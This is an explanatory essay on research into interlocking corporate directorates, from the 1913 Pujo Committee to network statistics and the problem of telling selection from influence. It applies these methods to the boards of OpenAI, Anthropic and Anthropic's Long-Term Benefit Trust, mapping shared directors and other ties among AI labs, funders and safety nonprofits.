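# Research on interlocking directorates and what it suggests for AI safety institutions

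## What a board interlock is and how interlocks are counted

A board interlock, or interlocking directorate, exists when one person sits on the boards of two organizations. Sociologists, management scholars and economists have studied interlocks for more than a century, mostly among large companies. They disagree about whether shared directors reduce competition, spread business practices, carry information, quiet critics, weaken oversight or hold an elite together. The same questions arise on a much smaller scale around AI safety, where funders, nonprofits and frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop the most capable AI models) draw some of their directors from overlapping groups of people.

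A board of directors, which many nonprofits call a board of trustees, has final authority over an organization. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and large transactions, and oversees the staff who handle daily operations. Some directors, called insiders, are the organization's own executives, and the rest come from outside. All of them owe the organization loyalty. Louis Brandeis, in *Other People's Money*, a 1913 attack on the power of bankers, quoted a New York court that treated directors as trustees, answerable to the corporation for any breach of trust. A person who sits on two boards owes loyalty to both organizations, and much of the worry about interlocks concerns cases where the organizations' interests conflict.

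Suppose a director of a foundation also sits on a charity's board. The foundation and the charity then have a direct interlock, and one person knows both organizations' business and has a vote in each. If another of the charity's directors sits on the board of an AI company, the foundation and the company have an indirect interlock. They share no director, so anything that passes between them has to pass in conversation among people who are meeting on the charity's business. Economists have begun to estimate the effects of the two kinds of interlock separately. Gopalan (2026), for example, tracks companies' gross margins after a new direct tie to a competitor and after a tie through an intermediate firm.

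A teaching outline from the University of Oregon distinguishes strong ties from weak ones. A tie is strong if the person linking two firms is an executive of at least one of them, and weak otherwise. For example, a lab's chief executive who sits on a nonprofit's board creates a strong tie, while a retired professor who sits on both boards creates a weak one. A simple count of shared directors treats the two cases alike.

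### The "money trust" and the research that followed

The study of interlocks began with a political fight over a "money trust" of New York financiers. After a public outcry, the House Banking Committee under Arsène Pujo investigated them. The Pujo Committee's *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) counted the board seats held by the partners or directors of five institutions: J. P. Morgan & Co., the First National Bank, the National City Bank, and two trust companies under Morgan's control. These men held 341 directorships in 112 corporations, whose combined resources or capitalization exceeded $22 billion. Of these seats, 118 were in 34 banks and trust companies, many of which were supposedly rivals.

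Whether this amounted to a money trust depended on the definition. The committee could not show a definite agreement to concentrate control of money and credit, but it did find a "community of interest" among a few financiers, who maintained it through stockholdings, shared directors and joint deals. The committee acknowledged that the national banks had withheld their internal records, and that it had no impartial evidence of abuse and little opportunity to look for any. It still recommended a ban on shared directors among potentially competing financial institutions, because it considered the opportunity for abuse dangerous enough to justify one. Defenders of the practice replied that banks would run out of competent directors. The committee answered with the example of a large Chicago bank whose president refused seats on the boards of its customers, and it suggested that boards of 24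 or 40 people could be smaller.

Brandeis drew harsher conclusions from the same evidence and called interlocking directorates "the root of many evils". His best-known illustration is an "endless chain" that begins when a Morgan partner on a railroad's board has the railroad sell its bonds to J. P. Morgan & Co. The firm borrows the purchase money from a trust company with a Morgan partner on its board, then resells the bonds to a life insurer that also has a Morgan partner on its board. The railroad spends the proceeds on rails from a steel company where a Morgan partner is also a director, and the chain continues through the economy. Brandeis conceded that this example was partly invented. He also said he would have opposed the practice even if it had been proven efficient, because he cared more about industrial and political liberty. He thought the committee's proposed ban, which covered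 only the directors of national banks, was far too narrow. Congress went further in the Clayton Act of 1914, and US antitrust law has barred competing corporations from sharing directors for more than a century (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025).

The Pujo report documents the ties in great detail but covers little of their effects, as does much of the later research. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle*, observe that once early scholars had shown that a well-connected elite existed, they assumed it mattered. Sociologists turned to tracing how interlocks affected corporate behavior only in the late 1980s.

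The sociologist Mark Mizruchi reviewed that work in "What Do Interlocks Do?" (1996), which is still the usual starting point. Smith and Sarabi's *"What do interlocks do" revisited* (2020) analyzed 718 publications that cite it. Mizruchi set out five proposed causes. Competitors may share directors in order to collude. An organization may appoint a director from a bank or supplier it depends on, either to win that party over (cooptation) or because that party wants to monitor it. A board may want distinguished names for the legitimacy they bring. Directors may join for the money, prestige and contacts. And interlocks may simply follow friendships within an upper class whose members already know one another. A single appointment can have several of these causes, which makes them hard to separate in data that record only who sat on which board. The effects Mizruchi discussed were corporate control,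 especially by banks, and what he called embeddedness, meaning the influence of a company's network of ties on its decisions, from political donations to takeover defenses.

### What does not count

None of Mizruchi's proposals can be tested with Brandeis's definition of "interlocking directorates", which covered "all intertwined conflicting interests, whatever the form", including contracts between a company and its own director. That breadth suited a campaign, but a researcher who wants to know what a shared director does has to distinguish the effect of sharing a director from the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

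Morgan & Co. and the First National Bank show how many other ties can accompany interlocks. According to the Pujo Committee, Morgan & Co. owned 14,500 of the bank's 100,000 shares, three Morgan partners sat on the bank's board, and since 1903 the two had bought some 70 security issues together, worth about $1.08 billion. Only the partners' seats are interlocks, and even those fit the term loosely, because Morgan & Co. was a partnership and had no board of its own. Mizruchi's definition covers such cases because it requires only that a person affiliated with one organization sit on the board of another. A foundation's program officer who joins a grantee's board therefore creates an interlock under this definition, but not under the stricter one, which requires one person to sit on both boards. The strict version is easier to apply, but anyone using it should list the staff cases separately,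 since they may matter as much.

Ownership differs from an interlock because it gives votes at shareholder meetings and a claim on profits, whether or not the owner has anyone on the board. In the early New England textile mills, the men who sat on several boards also owned the companies in common. The sociologist William Domhoff, who describes the mills on his site Who Rules America, also treats companies' gifts to nonprofits as a separate link from shared directors. A grant makes the recipient dependent on the funder but doesn't give the funder a vote. An employee who moves from a funder to a lab brings knowledge and friendships but no longer has the authority of the old job. Spouses on two different boards may talk every evening, but neither can vote in the other's organization. Members of an advisory council offer opinions that the board can ignore.

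Board observers, who attend meetings without a vote, are the hardest group to justify leaving out of an interlock count. Brandeis complained that courts wrongly assumed directors had influence only through voting, when their most effective work happens before any vote. If he was right, an observer who hears the discussion and can speak in it has much of what makes a director important, though not the legal duty. The sensible course is to record observers, owners, grants and staff moves as separate kinds of tie, and then check whether shared directors explain anything further.

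### Counting shared directors

In this example, five people fill the boards of four organizations: a funder F, a nonprofit N, a lab L, and an evaluator E that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The matrix A records their seats, with a row for each person and a column for each organization. An entry is 1 if the person sits on that organization's board and 0 otherwise.

| | F | N | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
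| P1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To count the directors two organizations share, we multiply the entries in their two columns row by row and add the products. A row contributes 1 only if that person sits on both boards. For F and N the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the shared director is P1. For F and L every product is zero, so they share no directors. The matrix product AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, gives the counts for all pairs at once.

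| AᵀA | F | N | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal gives the size of each board, and the other entries give the shared directors. Multiplying in the other order, AAᵀ, produces the corresponding table for people: how many boards each pair of directors has in common. (Some authors start with boards in the rows, as *The Swiss Board Directors Network in 2009* (2011) does, and then the two products trade places.)

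Three of the six pairs have a direct interlock: F with N, N with L, and N with E. Density is the share of possible ties that exist, here 3/6, or 50%, which would be extremely high for a large network. Among the 25 companies that shared directors with Citigroup around 2005, Domhoff found 37 of 300 possible ties, a density of 12%. Chu and Davis counted about seven ties per company in the S&P 1500 in 2000, a density of less than 1%. Density falls as a network grows unless every board keeps adding ties, so a cluster of four or ten organizations will look dense compared with large corporate networks almost regardless of what its members do.

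Centrality measures how well placed a board is in the network, and there are several versions. The simplest is the number of ties, which is three for N and one for each of the others. Eigenvector centrality also takes into account how well connected a board's neighbors are, by making each board's score proportional to the sum of its neighbors' scores. N scores √3, or about 1.7, times as much as each of the others. Betweenness counts how often a board lies on the shortest route between two others, and N lies on all three such routes. F can reach L only through P1 and P2, who both sit on N's board. If P2 resigned from N, L would have no tie to any other board.

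A central board creates many indirect ties. Thirteen people connected Citigroup to those 25 companies, which put all 300 pairs of companies within two steps of each other, although only 37 pairs shared a director. A single director on many boards can also create many ties. Someone on k boards creates k(k − 1)/2 of them. Chu and Davis give the example of Vernon Jordan, whose nine seats produced 36 ties between companies. In the toy network, if P1 also joined L and E, all six pairs would be tied and the density would double to 1.

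The table of shared directors cannot show that kind of concentration. If three boards are all tied to one another, the off-diagonal entries are the same whether one director sits on all three or a different person links each pair. In the first case, though, all three ties disappear if that director gives up board work. The original matrix A is worth keeping because it distinguishes the two cases.

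### How much overlap chance produces

Boards that draw their members from the same small group of people will often share members by chance. Suppose two boards of seven are each chosen at random from 100 eligible people. The chance that the second board includes none of the first board's members is 93/100 × 92/99 × … × 87/94, or about 0.59, so the two boards share at least one member about 41% of the time. With 300 eligible people the figure falls to about 15%, and with 1,000 to about 5%.

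If four such boards drew their members at random from 100 people, about two and a half of the six pairs would be tied on average, and all four boards would be separate less than 4% of the time. The toy network, with its density of 0.5, looks even less remarkable. It has three tied pairs, but if each of its boards drew its members at random from the same five people, the average would be 3.9.

Real boards do not choose directors at random, and some people get far more invitations than others, which raises the baseline. If ten of the hundred people fill, on average, half the seats on each board of seven, the expected number of directors shared by two boards rises from about 0.5 to about 1.4 with no coordination between the boards. The bankers' claim in 1913 that competent directors were scarce was, in effect, a claim that the pool was small. For AI safety organizations, the size of the pool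 is hard to determine, and the baseline depends heavily on it.

One way around the problem is to fix the number of boards each director sits on and the number of directors on each board, and randomize only who sits with whom. Newman, Strogatz and Watts, in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (2001), did this with 914 boards from the 1999 Fortune 1000, where directors usually sat on one board and boards typically had about ten members. The expected number of fellow directors per person is then the average number of boards per director times the ratio of the average of k(k − 1) to the average of k, where k is board size. The ratio gives large boards extra weight because more people sit on them.

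The formula predicted an average of 14.53 fellow directors per person, and the real average was 14.44. The model did equally well on clustering, the tendency of two people with a common acquaintance to know each other. It predicted 0.590, and the data gave 0.588. Most of this clustering is automatic, because everyone on a board sits with everyone else on it, so a high figure does not by itself show a close-knit elite. In the toy network, P1, P2 and P4 form a closed triangle because all three are directors of N.

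The model failed when Newman and colleagues looked at boards instead of people. Far more boards than predicted were tied to very few or very many other boards. They proposed that "big-shots work with other big-shots", and the data supported this. The more boards a director sat on, the more boards that director's colleagues tended to sit on. They concluded that the random network is most useful as a null model, a baseline from which departures are informative. Such a departure is easy to see among 914 boards. Among ten, it would have to be extreme to be distinguishable from luck, and even then the cause could be selection, the tendency of organizations that are already alike to pick the same people.

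Short paths between boards call for the same caution. Gerald Davis, Mina Yoo and Wayne Baker (2003) studied nearly 7,700 directors of Fortune 1000 companies. The University of Michigan's *America's corporate boards are separated by just four handshakes* reports their finding that one board could reach another in 3.7 steps on average. Citing the same study, Chu and Davis write that a flu virus that infected the board of J.P. Morgan Chase in January 2001 could have reached 80% of the Fortune 1000 by May through monthly board meetings alone.

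A random network also has short paths, so short paths alone are weak evidence of an inner circle. In the simplest kind of random network, the average distance is roughly the logarithm of the number of boards divided by the logarithm of the number of ties per board. For a thousand boards with seven ties each, that is about 3.5. This estimate is rough because real ties are much more uneven, but *The Small World of Corporate Boards* (2006) found that a random graph model explained the connectedness of boards remarkably well in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

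The pattern's persistence is more telling. Average distances between large US companies barely changed from 1982 to 1999, even as individual directors came and went, though they lengthened in the following decade. Recruitment through acquaintances probably helped to sustain the pattern. Almost every time Jordan joined another board, he had already served elsewhere with someone on it. Davis and his colleagues thought short paths strongly favor the spread of information and ideas, but they would not argue that such paths are enough to give directors a common outlook or make companies behave alike.

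## Who sits on which boards among AI funders, nonprofits and labs

In the toy network, the funder could reach the lab only through a nonprofit's board. The real ties were once more direct. From 2017 to 2021, the head of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a large funder of AI safety work, sat on OpenAI's board. Until 2024, one of Open Philanthropy's program officers sat on Anthropic's. On their autumn 2026 rosters, OpenAI and Anthropic share no directors, and the only people listed twice are the nine who sit on both of OpenAI's boards.

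Several of the people with the board ties described above came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its members have put much of their money into global health and reducing the risks of AI.

OpenAI has two boards because it began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors.

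Anthropic is also a PBC, with one board of seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who worked through the company's charter, holders of common stock elect two directors and outside investors elect one. The other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

### The record of seats

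A dash with no end year means the person still held the seat as of the latest roster, which dates from September 2026 for OpenAI and October 2026 for Anthropic and the trust. Years for OpenAI count from when a person joined the nonprofit's board. No seat on the Group's board in its present form began before October 2025.

| Person | Body | Role | Years | Main position elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
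| Holden Karnofsky | OpenAI nonprofit | Director | 2017–2021 | Head of Open Philanthropy |
| Tasha McCauley | OpenAI nonprofit | Director | 2018–2023 | Technology entrepreneur; for part of that time a trustee of Effective Ventures UK |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI nonprofit | Director | 2021–2023 | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director, chief executive | 2015–2023, 2024– | |
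| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director | 2018– | Chief executive of Quora |
| Bret Taylor | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Chair | 2023– | Co-founder of Sierra, an AI company |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director | 2024– | Former head of the Gates Foundation |
| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director | 2024– | Former Sony executive |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director | 2024– | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
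| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director | 2025– | Global Infrastructure Partners |
| David Vélez | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director | July 2026– | Chairman and chief executive of Nubank |
| Robin Vince | OpenAI Foundation and Group | Director | July 2026– | Chairman and chief executive of BNY |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation | Director; observer at the Group | 2024– | Carnegie Mellon University |
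| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation | Director; observer at the Group | Sept. 2026– | US government adviser; founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Director, chief executive | 2021– | |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | Chair, president | 2021– | |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Anthropic | Director | until 2024 | Program officer at Open Philanthropy |
| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic | Director | 2023– | Spark Capital, an investor |
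| Jay Kreps | Anthropic | Director | 2024–May 2026 | Chief executive of Confluent |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic | Director | 2025– | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic | Director | 2026– | Former Microsoft finance chief and White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic | Director | 2026– | Chief executive of Novartis |
| Neil Buddy Shah | LTBT | Trustee, chair | 2023– | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
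| Jason Matheny | LTBT | Trustee | 2023 | Chief executive of RAND |
| Paul Christiano | LTBT | Trustee | 2023–2024 | Founder of ARC |
| Kanika Bahl | LTBT | Trustee | 2023–2026 | Chief executive of Evidence Action |
| Zach Robinson | LTBT | Trustee | 2023–2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US at appointment |
| Richard Fontaine | LTBT | Trustee | 2025– | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) |
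| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | LTBT | Trustee | 2026, to August | Former California Supreme Court justice |
| Ben Bernanke | LTBT | Trustee | July 2026– | Former Federal Reserve chair |
| Chris Stubbs | LTBT | Trustee | Oct. 2026– | Harvard astrophysicist |

For OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2023, the table includes only directors with links to AI safety funders and nonprofits, plus three who sit on the board today (Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor). It leaves out others, such as the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. McCauley and Toner left after the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

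The newest entries for OpenAI are Vélez, Vince and Christiano. Dina (2026) reported on July 22, in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, that the OpenAI Foundation had put Vélez and Vince on both boards. On September 9, Christiano (2026) explained why he accepted a seat in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trust's four trustees as of October 21 and one vacancy, which opened when Cuéllar left for a job at Anthropic. Directories are less reliable. Palazzolo's profile of Anthropic for The Information, last updated in May 2026, still included Matheny, who had left the trust in December 2023. A count based on that profile would have included a tie between RAND and the trust more than two years after that tie ended.

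Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are consistent with the October roster where the two overlap. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on the filing of October 26, reports that Hastings is lead independent director, Narasimhan and Liddell sit on a new safety and risk committee, and Shah chairs the trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, lists Daniela Amodei as chair of the board and Dario Amodei as a director.

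The number of seats the trust controls can differ from the number of directors it has in place. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the usual figure of four trust-controlled seats out of seven. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Kreps then resigned in May, and his seat was still empty when loops wrote on October 7. The trust had therefore elected three of the six sitting directors, and by loops's reading of the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

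### Which boards share directors now

The counting method from the previous section gives this table for the four current rosters, with the size of each body on the diagonal.

| | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group | Anthropic | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI Group | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| LTBT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Twenty-one people fill the 30 board seats. One of the six pairs of boards shares directors, a density of 17%, and that pair is a parent and its subsidiary.

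OpenAI says it put the Foundation's directors on the Group's board to keep the mission and the business together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Two of them, Kolter and Christiano, attend the Group's board only as observers. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Christiano has joined. If Brandeis was right that directors do their most effective work before any vote, the two boards are even closer than the number of shared directors suggests, because the same eleven people can attend both boards' meetings.

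In October 2025 OpenAI also promised that within a year a second Foundation director would move to serving only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment, seven weeks before the deadline, gave the Foundation its second such director, but he came from outside, so nobody had to give up a seat on the Group's board. With Vélez and Vince on both boards, the number of shared directors rose from seven to nine over the year.

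The zeros in the table are weak evidence that these circles are separate. Antitrust law alone would keep rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic from sharing directors, however well those directors knew one another. Another zero is explained by Anthropic having set up the trust to be independent of its management. Chance could explain the others. If OpenAI's eleven directors, Anthropic's six and the four trustees were drawn at random from 100 eligible people, nobody would be in more than one group about 23% of the time, or about 63% of the time with 300 eligible people.

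Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. A researcher who pooled every roster since 2023 would record a tie between the bodies that oversee two rival labs, although Christiano never held both seats at once. What he learned as a trustee may still be useful to him, but his tie to Anthropic's trust is one of former service, like an employee's move between firms.

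#### Ties to outside organizations

The four bodies have more ties to organizations outside the table than to each other. Vélez runs and chairs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Vince runs and chairs BNY, a large US financial company, so OpenAI has direct interlocks with both. Vince also sits on the boards of a New York hospital and a performing arts center. Narasimhan connects Anthropic to the drugmaker Novartis, and Razavi connects it to Spark Capital. The trust has ties to a global health charity through Shah and to a national security think tank through Fontaine. All of these ties are strong, meaning that the person is an executive of one of the two organizations, except Vince's ties to the hospital and arts center and perhaps Razavi's to Spark Capital.

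Among these current positions, the only link to an AI safety nonprofit is Christiano's connection to ARC, which researches how to align AI systems with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation calls him ARC's founder, but a founder may no longer be a director, so the link could be a current interlock or only a past affiliation.

#### Ties that have ended

At least eight ties between these bodies and funders, nonprofits or research institutes have ended. OpenAI had three. Karnofsky linked it to Open Philanthropy, McCauley to Effective Ventures UK, and Toner to CSET. Effective Ventures UK was one of two charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar projects. Anthropic's board had one tie, to Open Philanthropy through Muehlhauser, who resigned in 2024. The trust had four, through people who led or had founded RAND, Evidence Action, ARC and Effective Ventures US.

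The strict definition would drop Toner and Muehlhauser from this list, because they were employees rather than board members of the organizations they connected to the labs. That would leave no link between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, even though an employee of a major safety funder had a vote on a frontier lab's board. The looser definition, which accepts staff on one side, seems better for this set of organizations.

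#### What the count leaves open

A full count should add five organizations to the four in the table above: Coefficient Giving; METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities; Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI); and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nine organizations make 36 pairs, and the table covers only six of them. The density could be anywhere from 1/36 (about 3%), if none of the other 30 pairs share a director, to 31/36 (about 86%), if all of them do.

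Twenty of the 30 open pairs would connect a lab, or one of the bodies above it, to the funder or a nonprofit. Judging by the outside positions in the table of seats, most current directors and trustees come from business and government, so many of these ties are unlikely. The other ten pairs are among the funder and the nonprofits, and the labs' rosters don't cover them. Checking them would show whether the funder's people also sit on the boards of the evaluators and research groups it funds. One person with seats on all five boards would link all ten pairs.

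Readers can check much of this in public records. US charities name their directors every year on a public tax return, Form 990, and charities in England and Wales name their trustees in an official register. The tax returns often appear a year or more after the period they cover, and these boards change frequently, so the returns may be out of date.

### Ties that are not board seats

Many of the connections that outsiders point to when they call AI safety a small world would not appear in any count of directors. The main ones among the people and organizations above are these:

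- Daniela and Dario Amodei are sister and brother. Daniela Amodei's husband is Karnofsky, who had left OpenAI's board by the end of 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.
- Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky's seat came with it. The same funder paid for the launch of CSET, where Toner worked, and gave grants to RAND and CNAS, whose chief executives have been trustees of the LTBT.
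- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group when the new structure took effect, a stake worth about $130 billion, and it holds a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.
- The LTBT's special class of Anthropic stock carries votes for directors and no claim on profits. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic.
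- All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, as Palazzolo notes. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.
- Shah was a managing director at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, before taking over the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Liddell was once chief financial officer of Microsoft, now a large shareholder in Anthropic's main rival. Vélez and Vince both worked at Goldman Sachs, Vince for 26 years.
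- Christiano is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

These ties differ a lot in strength. A marriage or a 26% stake is likely to matter more than a past job at a bank with tens of thousands of employees, and the Goldman Sachs link is probably the kind of coincidence that occurs when companies recruit directors from finance. Christiano's post at the government center is the most important tie for readers interested in evaluators, because it connects a lab's overseer to an official tester of that lab's models. His recusal is meant to keep him out of decisions where the two roles would conflict.

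The strongest ties also tend to involve the same few people. Karnofsky appears in the list under marriage, grants and former OpenAI directors, and between 2017 and 2021 his board seat was one of several connections between Open Philanthropy and the people building AI at OpenAI. Similarly, while Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, Karnofsky was married to the company's president. A roster alone can't show how much either board seat added to the other connections.

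### How the trustees' backgrounds changed

The LTBT's membership has changed more than that of any other body here except OpenAI's old board. Anthropic's directors picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic announced them in 2023 as Christiano, Robinson, Bahl, Shah and Matheny. Only Christiano worked mainly on technical AI safety research. Robinson ran an organization at the center of effective altruism. Bahl and Shah led global health charities, a field that effective altruists have funded heavily, and Matheny led RAND, which does much of its research on defense and security.

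Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the government's AI Safety Institute. Fontaine joined in 2025. Bahl and Robinson left in 2026 when Cuéllar joined. Bernanke joined that July and Stubbs that October. The trust has not had all five seats filled since Matheny left.

In October 2026 Shah was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. The other three trustees came from national security, economics and physics. Stubbs, the physicist, is best known for helping to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. None of the four had made a career in AI safety research or had come to the trust from running an effective altruist organization.

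Anthropic's description of the trust has hardly changed in the meantime. In both the 2023 announcement and the cover of the November 2026 filing, Anthropic credits the trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Three of those fields are easy to match to a sitting trustee. The closest match for AI safety is Stubbs, who has written about keeping AI-assisted research reproducible when models give different answers to the same question, which is a different subject from whether a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

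That description of the trustees seems right, but it is less clear that their backgrounds affect their choices. The trust's main job so far has been to elect directors. When Bahl and Robinson were still trustees and the trust had closer links to effective altruism, it chose Kreps, who ran a data software company, and Hastings. After its links shifted towards government and science, it chose Liddell and Narasimhan, who are also experienced executives. The loss of Christiano's expertise would matter more if the trustees had to judge for themselves whether Anthropic's safety evidence was sound, since none of the four now has a background in producing or testing such evidence.

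The trust may keep moving away from its original makeup, because trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust agreement was not public in early October, and loops cautioned that it might contain further rules about selection. If the trustees simply voted, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke chose Stubbs. Of those three, only Shah had been picked by Anthropic's directors in 2023.

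## Whether a shared director causes anything

Suppose researchers checked the 30 open pairs of AI organizations and found that those with a shared director had unusually similar safety policies. The director might have carried a policy from one board to the other. Or the two organizations might have agreed from the start, and appointed the same person because that person agreed with both. This second possibility, called selection, is the main reason people inside the field have doubted its findings.

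### The "so what?" question

Mizruchi summed up these doubts as the "so what?" question. Cronin (2011), in *Networks of corporate power revisited*, describes how this question applied to a landmark 1985 book by Stokman, Ziegler and Scott, which mapped interlocks among the 200 largest firms in each of ten mostly European countries. The interlocks formed clear structures that differed by country and roughly matched how companies there raised money. But boards could simply have recruited people they met while raising money. There was little evidence that the structures affected what companies did or how well they performed, and research on interlocks declined sharply for some years.

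Mizruchi's 1996 review found studies that linked interlocks to takeover defenses, acquisitions, executive pay, political donations and corporate philanthropy. Boards decide most of these matters themselves. There was much less evidence on everyday operations, and the evidence on profits was mixed. Cronin also points out that much of the performance research was cross-sectional, meaning it compared companies at a single point in time. Such comparisons can't show whether the interlocks or the performance came first. If companies tend to appoint bankers when they run short of cash, then companies with bankers on their boards will look weak even if the bankers are helping.

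Some reasons for appointing a director have little to do with the director's other organization. Yue (2012), in *Asymmetric Effects of Fashions on the Formation and Dissolution of Networks*, studied how fashion affected large US companies' interlocks with internet companies between 1996 and 2006. Domhoff, on Who Rules America, quotes three business school professors who suspect that interlocks are often "a fortuitous by-product" of boards' preference for experienced directors. The professors also think the resulting network is "highly consequential for board decision making", because a director who has been through a merger elsewhere will draw on that experience.

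So a tie that nobody planned can still have effects, but it is less clear that the shared seat causes them. A director who had retired from the other board a year earlier would bring nearly the same experience, yet the two boards would not be counted as interlocked.

### How selection imitates influence

Suppose 200 firms each share a director with one other firm. Half of them face a takeover threat, and 60% of these adopt a defense against it. In the other half, 20% adopt one. Firms share directors only with firms in the same half, and no board influences any other.

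Eighty firms adopt the defense, 60 of them threatened and 20 safe, so their partners are also 60 threatened firms and 20 safe ones. Of these partners, 36 threatened firms (60% of 60) and 4 safe firms (20% of 20) adopt, for a total of 40 out of 80. By the same arithmetic, 40 of the non-adopters' 120 partners adopt.

| | Partner adopted | Partner did not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened firms that adopt | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
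| Safe firms that adopt | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All firms that adopt | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

In the upper rows, the partner's choice makes no difference to whether a firm adopts the defense. In the bottom row, firms tied to an adopter are one and a half times as likely to adopt, but a firm with an adopting partner is probably threatened, and the threat accounts for the whole difference. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that directors spread the defense.

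Comparing threatened firms only with each other removes the false effect, but researchers rarely know exactly which firms feel threatened and might use a stand-in such as a low share price. Suppose the stand-in classifies 80% of the firms in each half correctly, with random errors. Among the firms classified as threatened, 57% of those tied to an adopter adopt, against 47% of those tied to a non-adopter. Among the rest, the figures are 37% and 24%. Controlling for this fairly good stand-in therefore reduces the gap only from 17 percentage points to between 10 and 13.

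### Why more data may not help

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that the problem is general. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is influence that travels along those ties. They start with two friends, Ian and Joey, and ask whether Ian would jump off a bridge if Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because they met through a shared love of jumping off bridges or of roller coasters, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is about to collapse. Restraining Joey would help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

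In Shalizi and Thomas's argument, applied to companies, each company has a hidden trait that affects both whom it shares directors with and what it does later. If company B adopted a defense last year, it probably has the trait. Companies that share directors tend to have the trait in common, so B's partner A probably has it too and is more likely to adopt the defense this year. B's past behavior therefore predicts A's future behavior whether or not B influences A. Shalizi and Thomas proved that data on ties and behavior alone cannot distinguish influence from a shared trait without strong assumptions. Controlling for A's own past behavior does not solve the problem, nor does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

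Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had proposed a way around the problem in a 2007 study of how obesity appeared to spread among friends. If Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey doesn't name Ian, then Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas a shared trait should produce equal estimates in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimate was still larger in the direction that influence would predict, compared with the half expected from an unbiased test. The same doubt applies to assuming that, when an executive joins another company's board, practices flow from the executive's own company to the one that offered the seat.

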